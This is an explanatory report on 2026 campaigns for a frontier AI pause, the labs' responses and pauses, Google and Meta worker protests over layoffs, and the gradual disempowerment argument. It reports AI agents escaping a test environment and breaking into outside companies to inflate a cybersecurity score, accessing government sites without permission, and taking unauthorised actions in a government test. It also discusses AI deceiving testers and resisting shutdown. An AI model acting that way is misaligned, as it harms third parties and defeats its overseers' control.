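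The demand also leaves open which labs count as "major". The organisers had dropped xAI from the route by July, and neither march went to Meta. Companies left off the list of signatories could carry on, but each company added to it would be another that could block the pause. Scher and colleagues think that even a deal between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it globally. They propose export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to hold back countries that stayed out, and sanctions if those failed. A company pledge can't impose either, but it could include a threshold for how close to the frontier a developer must be before its signature is needed, and a clause releasing everyone if a newcomer overtook them.

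The objection that someone could train a model in secret is harder to answer. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever carries on could take the lead. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* treats the difficulty of verifying frontier capability as the decisive objection to the pause. Counting chips avoids this difficulty because inspectors would need to know only whether someone had used enough computing power to train a hidden model, not how capable the model was.

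Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* says that AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think this dependence makes monitoring practical, since the chips are specialised and expensive and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Their argument is stronger for now, but it would weaken if small groups of chips became enough to train a dangerous model.

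Finally, a company may prefer to race. The worked example assumed that both companies would rather pause together than race together. A company that expected to win might value the race at 5 and a joint pause at 3. It would refuse to sign, and because the pledge needs every signature, all the others would be free to race too.

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for slowing down. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. The natural reply is a law with penalties large enough to make racing unattractive even to the leader. A public pledge to stop if everyone else does can still be useful before such a law passes, because a company that refuses to make it can no longer blame its competitors.

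### What the companies answered

None of the companies rejected the idea outright. Hassabis and Amodei had spoken favorably of it at Davos but made no commitment. Semafor reports that both men said during 2026 that a slower pace would be safer, but that they could not slow down alone. This accurately describes a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not a promise to pause.

Anthropic went further in its June essay, saying the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It promised to help build systems that developers could use to check on one another. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

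Two of the July marchers read this passage differently. Sloan thought it had "a few extra clauses" but kept the spirit of the demand. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is not the same as committing to it. Trazzi is right about the wording, since a company can revise an expectation without breaking its word. The verification condition matters at least as much. Anthropic wanted a way to check in place before any pause, whereas the marchers wanted the promise immediately. The worked example gives Anthropic a good reason to be careful about pausing, because an honest company that cannot detect cheating may end up with nothing. It gives much less reason to avoid a promise that takes effect only once the checks exist.

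OpenAI answered indirectly four days later. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say what OpenAI would do if its rivals stopped. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028. Trazzi wants a pause to prevent this automation of AI research.

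The organisers, Stop The AI Race, cited an older promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing if another lab is closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. That promise differs from a pause by everyone because it would leave the other lab free to finish building the technology.

After the march, the companies' language changed quickly. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. By the end of the month, employees of the leading companies had published a statement urging Washington to support a way of slowing development, and Altman was telling reporters that pacing it was in everyone's interest. In September he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival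 labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. Karpf reports that both Altman and Musk responded favourably.

The companies had just seen their own systems break into other people's computers. That explains the change better than a march of a few hundred people does, so the timing does not show that the march persuaded them.

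### The pauses of August to November 2026

The companies then stopped some of their work without waiting for one another, which the marchers had not asked for. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

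About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had taken a similar step, pausing the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's two-week pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the article, welcomed both pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

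OpenAI paused in September for the second time in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes. This time it halted training of its most advanced models after its agents had gone beyond their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's condition for resuming, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI resumed on 1 October. It also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was not a pause in development, because the company had already built the model.

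Anthropic's next delay most resembled what the marchers wanted. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and its protection against theft. No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

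These pauses went beyond the demand because each company stopped while its rivals were free to continue. They also show that the worked example overstates the loss from pausing alone. In the example, a company that pauses alone gets nothing, but a real company with a lead of a few months can stop for a few weeks and remain competitive. The claim "We cannot slow down alone" is therefore too broad, although it may still be true of a pause that lasts for years.

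They fell well short in other respects. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume. No outside body could keep the work stopped, and neither company's decision committed any other company. Separate pauses may even leave the overall pace of the race much the same if one company catches up while another waits.

The difference in length reflects a disagreement about what the time is for. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build and test their systems, so a few weeks of better security and alignment work can reduce it. Scher and colleagues think that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system and that even a five-year pause might be too short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that good practice solves most of the problems with current systems but considers Anthropic's best standards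 "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build.

Amodei's November essay also proposed principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, the principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could do some of the checking that a pause requires. Unlike a voluntary pledge, such laws would also bind companies that would rather not slow down. But an American law would not bind developers in China, and a company can support one without promising to stop.

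No company had made the pledge by early December 2026. Anthropic's June statement came closest, but it expressed only an expectation, which depended on verification systems that nobody had built.

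## What tech employees demanded about their jobs

On Thursday 16 July, five days after the San Francisco march, members of the Alphabet Workers Union took a petition about layoffs to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They asked for better terms for people who lose their jobs and a fairer system of performance ratings, but did not ask Google to stop building anything.

The union has about 1,400 members in a company that employs nearly 191,000 people, according to Quartz (2026). American law requires an employer to bargain with a union only where a majority of a group of employees supports the union, so a union this small has to rely mostly on petitions and publicity.

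### The rally in Mountain View

About 20 employees began delivering the petition at 9 a.m. They went to the offices of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, and of two senior vice presidents, Rick Osterloh and Nick Fox. All three were out, so the employees slid copies under their doors. Kaylee Lubick, a software engineer who had flown across the country to take part, says in KALW's *Google workers are demanding job security protections* that the union had emailed ahead but found "Lights off in their suites, door locked, nobody's home". At the office of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, a staff member promised to pass the petition on. Union leaders told KQED that the conversation was productive.

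The rally followed around midday. KQED reported dozens of protesters, HRKatha's *Google employees rally for stronger job security* (2026) reported nearly 100, and ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported more than 100. A fair estimate of attendance is about 100.

The number of signatures is better evidence of support than the size of the crowd. More than 4,500 people signed the petition, over three times the union's membership and about 2.4% of Alphabet's worldwide workforce. The share of eligible people who signed was higher, because the petition was only for employees in the United States and Canada. According to the campaign's main page, the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* (2026), the petition had just over 400 signatures when it began circulating inside the company in January 2025, more than 2,000 when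 the union first delivered it that April, and more than 3,800 a year later.

Quartz reports that Google gave no substantive response to the 2025 delivery. In July 2026 the union again asked for a reply within two weeks. A Google spokesperson told KALW that the company was aware of the activity on its campus and respected people's right to express their opinions, but the spokesperson did not address the demands.

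### The four demands

The Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* (2025) contains the full letter to Pichai, including four demands about layoffs.

**Guaranteed severance.** The union wants everyone Google lays off to get "a guaranteed minimum severance package equal to the packages offered in January 2023". Those packages started at 16 weeks of salary, according to *1,300+ Google Workers Petition For Fair Layoffs At Perilous Juncture* (Ascott, 2025). The union says severance has slowly shrunk since then. With a guarantee, employees would know in advance the least they could expect, and Google could not offer less in a later round.

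The severance the workers demanded would cost Google little compared with its profits. If the company laid off 3,000 engineers with an average salary of $200,000 (an invented figure), 16 weeks' pay would come to about $185 million. That is less than half of one percent of Alphabet's operating income in its latest quarter, which was $39.7 billion according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

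**Buyouts before layoffs.** The letter says, "Voluntary layoffs must be offered before performing involuntary layoffs", and asks that a buyout be worth at least as much as the guaranteed severance. An engineer about to retire could then leave with a payment, and a colleague who needed the job might keep it. Google could still lay others off if too few people volunteered.

The union has made the most progress on this demand. Since the campaign began, Google has offered what it calls voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees, though this counts everyone who was eligible, not the smaller number who accepted. The union treats the offers as proof that organising works, and quotes Pichai as saying that the company introduced them after listening to employees. But the union may be claiming too much credit for the first large round, which came on 30 January 2025, only 23 days after the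 petition began circulating. Google could easily have planned it before then. Futurism wrote at the time that Google had given the petitioners what they asked for, but that offer covered a single division, and the union wants a rule that applies before every round of forced layoffs.

**No GRAD quotas.** GRAD (Googler Reviews and Development) is Google's performance review system. The union wants ratings to reflect performance, and says they "cannot be given or changed to achieve a forced distribution". If managers had to give one in ten engineers a low rating, someone on a team of ten would get one even if all ten did good work, and would be more likely to lose their job in the next round of cuts. Nobel Barakat, a Google software engineer, described colleagues working "longer and longer days" in the hope of avoiding a sudden bad rating.

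The union says that managers can give each rating to only a set percentage of workers, but Google denies that it forces ratings into a fixed distribution. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the ratings, and even those might not be enough, because informal guidance to managers could produce the same distribution as a formal quota. KQED reports that the workers want to abolish GRAD, but the letter asks only for an end to the quotas.

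The union wants employees to be able to take severance as "an extension of paid garden leave", during which they stay on the payroll without working, instead of as a single payment. This matters most to people on work visas. An engineer on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new employer to sponsor them. If Google paid 16 weeks' severance as a lump sum, the engineer would have about nine weeks to find a job. If it paid the same money as leave, the 60 days would normally start 16 weeks later, giving the engineer about 25 weeks in total. The engineer would also keep employee health insurance for longer.

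The union added this demand to the letter on 8 October 2025, after 2,319 people had signed, so roughly half of the 4,500 signatures are on a version without it.

None of these demands would stop Google from cutting jobs. The letter says that "difficult decisions are sometimes necessary for the good of the business" and asks Google to make layoffs less frightening and less costly for the people who lose their jobs. California Governor Gavin Newsom had taken up a similar idea in May. His executive order on preparing for job losses caused by AI listed severance standards among the policy options.

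### What the Google employees said about AI

Neither the letter nor the campaign's main page mentions AI, and speakers at the rally made complaints about layoffs that weren't specific to it. Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, spoke mostly about profit. Koul said that Google's managers had blamed each round of layoffs on economic headwinds while the company's value rose from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion. One speaker described a colleague who brought a four-year-old to "take your child to work day" and learned on arrival that the job was gone.

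HRKatha reports that employees were worried about AI's growing role in performance evaluations and unsure how it would affect their careers. People Matters' *4,500 Google employees demand layoff protections from Sundar Pichai amid AI push*, which summarises a Guardian report, says that several employees raised concerns about AI's role in their daily work and its effect on future jobs. NDTV's *Amid Google's AI Push, 4,500 Employees Write To Sundar Pichai Over Layoffs* says workers' biggest concern is whether their jobs will survive AI, but quotes no worker saying so.

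*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Dan Freedman, a union member who has been an engineer at Google for 14 years. A month before the rally, he described pressure to do more work and to "use this thing that doesn't work to do that work". Freedman objected that managers were imposing AI before it was good enough, whereas the marchers in San Francisco feared that it would become too capable for people to control.

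No account of the rally mentions a speaker warning that AI could endanger humanity. The accounts quote only a few speakers, so someone may have raised it, but it was not part of the union's public case. The rally does not support headlines saying that tech workers took up both causes.

Google employees had protested before about wider harms, including military contracts. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, told Bansal that protests from about 2014 to 2019 were mostly about wider issues like these. Employers largely ignored the protesters or retaliated against them, and workers then turned to their own pay and conditions.

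Layoffs now give employees a reason to organise but also make organising riskier. Freedman said conversations about organising at Google had doubled in a year. But Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over its military work, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced tech workers' influence. Freedman thought the union needed to win job security before it could make "more powerful demands".

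### The protests at Meta and Oracle

AI was much more central to the dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In April 2026 the company began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* explains that the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, is meant to train AI agents to use computers more as people do. In a memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

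On 12 May employees put up flyers in at least five of Meta's American offices that called its tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked colleagues to sign a petition. In *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, a web user called zeroonetwothree reproduced its main demand, that Meta "not collect employee “computer-use” data for the purposes of training AI Models". The petitioners also complained that Meta did not produce a completed privacy review when employees asked about such reviews. More than 1,600 people signed.

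As well as having privacy concerns, many employees believed they were training the systems meant to replace them, according to HCAMag's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls*. Bosworth's memo gave them some reason to think so, although an agent that does most of the work could still leave a job for the person checking it. Later in May, Meta cut around 10% of its workforce. It had also moved thousands of employees to AI teams, and one of them asked in an internal chat to swap places with someone being laid off.

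Meta made a small concession to the petition in June, when it said employees could pause the data collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. The recording otherwise continued, so Meta did not meet the petition's main demand.

At Oracle, a business software company, the protesters had already lost their jobs. After mass layoffs on 31 March, former employees wrote a joint letter asking for higher severance and longer health coverage. They also claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. Bansal says over 600 people signed. That may be too high, because at one stage the organisers counted just over 200 confirmed signers and about 600 people in conversation with them. Oracle told the group it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, and an organiser said unnamed staff replied through a ticketing system without giving an explanation.

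The Oracle workers and the Google union made similar demands, but the Oracle workers were negotiating after losing their jobs. This is a good argument for the Google union's approach, because employees have more influence over a company than former employees do.

### The number of layoffs

Tech companies announced more than 10,000 layoffs in the Bay Area between the start of 2026 and late June, more than double the number in the same period of 2025. *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* (Cao, 2026) bases this figure on companies' filings with the state. The figure doesn't subtract new hires, so it doesn't measure how far tech employment in the region fell.

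In January 2023, Google laid off about 6% of its workforce, by far its largest round of layoffs. The union's campaign page lists 20,000 layoffs for that year, but news reports, and Koul at the rally, put the January round at 12,000. TechSpot counts more than 14,000 layoffs at Alphabet from the start of 2023 to July 2026, most of them in 2023. Later layoffs included hundreds of people in hardware, engineering and the Assistant team in January 2026, and an undisclosed number at Google Cloud in May. KQED cites a TechCrunch estimate that Google laid off 1,500 to 3,000 engineers in 2026.

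Google has also kept hiring. If the 12,000 people it cut were about 6% of its workforce, it had roughly 200,000 employees before then, and it still has nearly 191,000. It must have filled many of the vacated jobs, though perhaps with different kinds of workers. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said hiring will continue as the company spends more on AI. This is little comfort to an engineer who has lost a job, but it is evidence against the idea that AI is drastically shrinking Google's workforce.

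### Whether AI caused the cuts

*AI-washing* means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic has a reason to do this, since investors would rather hear that AI has made it more efficient than that its managers misjudged demand. Mazo says AI companies' promises of automation have created a "permission structure" for layoffs. By her account, managers can cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work, or because that expectation makes the cuts easier to defend.

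Google has not blamed AI for its layoffs, so it cannot be guilty of AI-washing in this sense. When Pichai announced 12,000 layoffs in 2023, he said that Google had hired for a "different economic reality" (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, so AI cannot have taken over the work of those employees. AI is a more plausible cause of the 2026 engineering cuts, because coding tools had improved greatly by then. KALW notes that Business Insider has linked Google's layoffs to its push for efficiency and its embrace of AI. But Google has not confirmed this, and DeepMind's Hassabis has said that companies trying to replace software developers with AI show "a lack of imagination".

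Companies can cut jobs because AI replaces workers' labour or because they need the salary money to pay for AI. If AI tools let 80 programmers do the work of 100, a company with 100 programmers can dismiss 20 and produce as much as before. But it might instead dismiss 20 to free up money for chips. AI would not be doing their work, so the company would have to give it to the other 80 or drop it. If the AI tools stopped working, the company would need the dismissed programmers back only in the first case.

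Oracle seems to fit both descriptions. BenefitsPRO (2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs could free up as much as $10 billion for AI data centres. That is half of the $20 billion Oracle reportedly lacked for data centres that year. But Oracle has also acknowledged that adopting AI led to some of its job cuts, and said in its annual report that this could continue.

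| Company | Jobs cut | Reported link to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,500–3,000 engineers in 2026 (estimate) | Google has not named AI as a cause | KQED, TechSpot |
| Meta | about 8,000 in May 2026 | moving spending to AI | ABC7 San Francisco, KQED |
| Oracle | about 21,000 over a year | AI adoption, and the cost of data centres | TechSpot, BenefitsPRO |
| Block | over 4,000 in February 2026 | chief executive cited efficiency from AI | TechSpot |
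| Microsoft | about 4,800 announced in 2026 | cuts came as it invested more in AI | People Matters |

Block, a payments company that cut almost half of its staff, is the clearest case of an employer saying that AI made workers unnecessary. It also calls for the most caution about AI-washing, because a chief executive's explanation doesn't prove that AI replaced the workers. Better evidence would be that the company kept up its output for a year or two without rehiring for the same roles. The table shows only that Microsoft's job cuts and investment happened at the same time.

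The Bay Area total mixes all these causes. Cao reports that economists attribute the cuts to companies reversing their pandemic hiring and putting more money into AI. Entry-level engineering jobs have been among the hardest hit. This could be because AI is taking over routine coding, or because companies that need to save money quickly have stopped training beginners. In a small closure that fits neither pattern, the lighting manufacturer Lumileds is shutting its San Jose plant, with the loss of 11 jobs, and a data centre is expected to take over the site.

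The reason for a layoff makes little difference to a California worker's finances, but it can matter legally elsewhere. The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* reports that courts in China have ruled that replacing someone with AI is not a lawful reason for dismissal. The Google petitioners didn't need to establish the company's reason, because guaranteed severance would help an employee equally whether the company wanted to replace them with software or spend their salary on chips.

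### The economists' warning

Two days before the rally, *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026) reported on "We Must Act Now", a statement hosted by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists "large-scale job displacement" among the possible risks and large gains in living standards among the possible benefits. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare now.

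The headline is a little misleading because not all of the nearly 200 signatories are economists. They include 15 Nobel laureates, but also Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar and Google's Jeff Dean. The industry signatures make it harder to dismiss worries about jobs as ignorance of the technology, though people who sell AI benefit when others believe it will transform the economy.

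The statement is about what could happen over a decade, so it isn't evidence that AI caused the layoffs of 2026. It does give employees a reason to seek guaranteed terms while their employers still need them.

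## How organisers linked job loss to loss of human control

The Google employees asked for better terms when they lose their jobs, and the marchers asked for a pause. Most of those who argued for linking the two causes were on the marchers' side. Stop AI had already paired the two threats in July 2025, when it told supporters that OpenAI was "threatening our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives". By the summer of 2026 campaigners were making three independent arguments: that the same technology would cause both job loss and loss of human control, that people who lose their economic value also lose their power, and that a movement with more causes would win more supporters.

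### One technology behind both harms

A campaign page, PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job*, makes the simplest version of the case. It tells readers that AI companies are racing to automate every job, and that "job loss is only the tip of the iceberg". The argument has four premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most work.
2. If they succeed, employers will use those systems in place of people.
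3. A system that could do most work could also do AI research, deceive its testers and resist shutdown.
4. Nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control.

If all four are true, the same project threatens people's jobs and their lives, so anyone who fears either outcome has a reason to oppose it.

As proof of the first premise, PauseAI misquotes OpenAI's mission as creating "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses those words to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The charter also says OpenAI will try to build AGI itself, so the premise still holds. But PauseAI goes too far in calling the automation of people's jobs "the stated goal", and "most economically valuable work" is less than "every job on the planet".

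OpenAI disputes the gloomier reading of the second premise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicted that people with cheap, capable AI "will find new ways to generate value", though he added that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes these principles as less concerned with AGI than the 2018 charter. Altman has a product to sell, so his optimism is weak evidence that jobs will survive. Still, PauseAI tells readers "This is not speculation" when its claim about what employers will do with such systems is a forecast.

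The link between the two fears depends mostly on the third premise, which is plausible for a very general system. An AI that could replace the whole staff of a software company would have to plan months ahead, write and run code, persuade customers and recover from setbacks, and all of those abilities would help it to evade human control. But the causes of the two harms only partly overlap. A translation program can put translators out of work without being able to evade human control, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July needed to be good at hacking but not at most jobs.

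PauseAI's page blurs this difference. Between the passages on jobs and on extinction, it lists decisions about hiring, loans, medical diagnosis and bail, and says companies and public bodies are handing them to "the same AI systems", though the systems are often different. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use in bail decisions, scores defendants using nine facts, such as their age and previous convictions. Such a score can be unfair, but it cannot design its own successor, and courts could keep using it during a pause on frontier models.

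Krueger, the AI researcher who founded Evitable, describes mass unemployment as an early stage of a process that could end in human extinction. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, he said AI was heading towards "mass unemployment, human disempowerment and, ultimately, potentially the end of our species". He expects AI to match people in every relevant respect first, and thinks such AI "already could take everybody's job". He thinks vastly more capable systems might follow shortly afterwards.

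Mass unemployment might not come before loss of human control, so people can't count on it as a warning. AI companies are trying to automate their own research early, so a dangerous system could emerge from a laboratory while most accountants and nurses still have jobs.

### Layoffs and the end of paid work

Both PauseAI and Krueger rely on the prediction that employers will eventually not need human workers, which goes far beyond the layoffs of 2026.

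Mehta's invitation to the July march contained the starkest version of the prediction, that human labour would lose all its value. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI will outperform people.

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2 worth of chips and electricity. No employer would then pay an accountant more than $2 for that hour. But if chips were so scarce that the system's owner could earn $50 an hour by using it for drug research, the owner would charge an accounting firm at least $50. An accountant who asks for $30 would then keep the work, even though the system does it just as well.

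Wages depend on what AI costs to use as well as on what it can do. If computing becomes cheap and plentiful, pay for any work that AI can do will fall towards the cost of running the AI. That pay could be too little to live on, even if it never reaches zero. People might still earn a living in jobs where customers want a human, such as childcare or live music.

Current layoffs are weak evidence for or against this prediction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the prediction with a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, neither healthy wages today nor a bad year for programmers would settle whether the prediction is true.

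Campaigners often move between the present and the future without marking the change. PauseAI begins with "AI is coming for your job" and soon asks what will become of society once its former workers "no longer have a seat at the table". By then it is discussing the loss of everyone's job, but it supports that step only with what companies hope to build. Senator Bernie Sanders does something similar in a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast before Krueger's interview. He says "We are already starting to see AI's impact" and then cites estimates that tens of millions of American jobs could disappear over the next ten years.

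Mehta's wording avoids this because it mentions only the prediction. But someone who had just lost a job at Oracle might easily have read it as a description of what had happened to them.

The slide makes the campaigners' case easier to attack. A critic can point out that Google is still hiring, which answers only the claim about the present, but a listener may think it answers the prediction too.

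### Gradual disempowerment

A paper by Kulveit and colleagues connects jobs to human survival without assuming a rogue AI. Krueger, one of its six authors, could bring the argument directly into the July campaign.

The paper calls an economy or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But firms also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

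They argue that AI would remove this dependence. As machines do more of the work, firms and states would need people less, and people's deliberate means of influence would weaken too. The economy and the government would then drift away from what people want, and each could make the other worse, for instance when companies that have grown rich from AI lobby against limits on its use. Eventually, people might be unable to get even the resources they need to survive.

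A strike is the clearest example. Suppose an insurance company earns $1 million a day, and its claims staff can stop all of that income by walking out. If software can do 90% of their work, a strike costs the company only $100,000 a day, so it can hold out ten times as long for the same loss. The staff lose most of their bargaining power as soon as a substitute is available, which may be years before they lose their jobs. This part of the argument applies most immediately to the employees who petitioned Google.

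The same reasoning applies to governments. Most rely heavily on taxes from their citizens, so they benefit when citizens are productive and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues note that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs its citizens less and can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, other countries could become more like rentier states. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check on governments, because human ones can refuse to fire on a crowd.

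Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for job loss, would make people dependent on the state just as the state was losing its reasons to serve them. Today a government that ruins a region's economy loses tax revenue, but if the region's people lived on government payments, the government would save money by cutting them off.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, this can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a cautious country falls behind its rivals. Workers at the Google rally instead accused the company of "putting profits over people", KQED reported, implying that managers could have chosen differently. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, kinder managers could slow the process but not stop it, because competitors would eventually displace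 them.

In the mild outcome the paper describes, people remain comfortable, and perhaps grow richer, but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities. The historical examples of oil states and public schooling support the claim that people could lose influence. They give much less support to the claim that people could starve in a rich economy, which is the claim that makes unemployment a threat to human survival.

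*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the severe version of the disempowerment argument in three steps: AI spreads widely, pushes people out of paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. It mostly proposes managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met, so the argument can lead to responses other than a pause.

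### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The most damaging objection is that if wages fell to nothing, from about 60% of American national income over the past century, that income would go to the owners of the machines. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that those owners are human. Governments run by humans could also tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Unless the AI is misaligned, the likely result is an extreme concentration of power among shareholders, executives and officials, rather than the disempowerment of everybody.

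Kulveit and colleagues reply with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and political power and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people. For all of humanity to lose power in the same way, AI systems would have to own or control wealth themselves, and the paper does not explain in much detail how that would happen.

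This objection considerably weakens the link between jobs and extinction but barely affects the argument about jobs. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares loses income and bargaining power whether a machine or a billionaire wins, and may not care which. A trade unionist could reject the conclusion about extinction and still find the paper's account of strikes and taxes alarming.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, doubts that AI systems would ever combine against people. An individual has always been nearly powerless against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person, and Chinese and American AIs seem unlikely to collude. The post therefore predicts "checks and balances forever". This only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, who do not assume a conspiracy. Competing factories can poison a river without one. The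 post makes a stronger argument that cheap copies of good models could spread ownership widely. If most households owned some productive AI, they would keep an income and some influence. However, they would also need access to chips, which are expensive.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that the story leaves out people's resistance. It contains only feedback that makes matters worse, he says, and society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He argues that conflict and organised action have repeatedly changed the course of earlier technologies. The July protests were small examples of this kind of opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and states to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Their answer is more convincing for a late stage,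 when people have already lost much of their power, than for 2026.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI can cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can bring down a solvent bank. A company that dismisses staff because it expects AI to do their work would be a small example. Job losses would then come early, for reasons largely unrelated to how close anyone is to building a dangerous system.

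The Alignment Forum notes also question the urgency, since a slow process gives people time to see what is going wrong and correct it, perhaps with AI's help, so much of the work can wait. This conflicts with the march's demand for an immediate promise. Supporters can reply that people would make the correction through strikes, votes and taxes, which weaken as the process goes on. That is a reason to secure rights early, but not necessarily to stop building models.

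Estimates of the danger vary widely. The notes include a guess that total disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The paper quotes another researcher, Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. Both estimates are personal judgements, and they are not directly comparable because Critch did not assume that the AI would be well aligned.

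### The case for a broad coalition

The political argument for joining the two fears is that politicians act when enough voters press them, that fear of extinction alone will not mobilise enough voters, and that people with other complaints about AI can help make up the shortfall. This argument does not depend on any claim about how AI works.

PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes set out the reasoning in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They say the public may see AI safety as an abstract cause pursued for future generations, and that movements defending people's own interests have usually grown larger than movements on behalf of others. They don't mention wages at this point, but few interests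 are more immediate to most people than their income.

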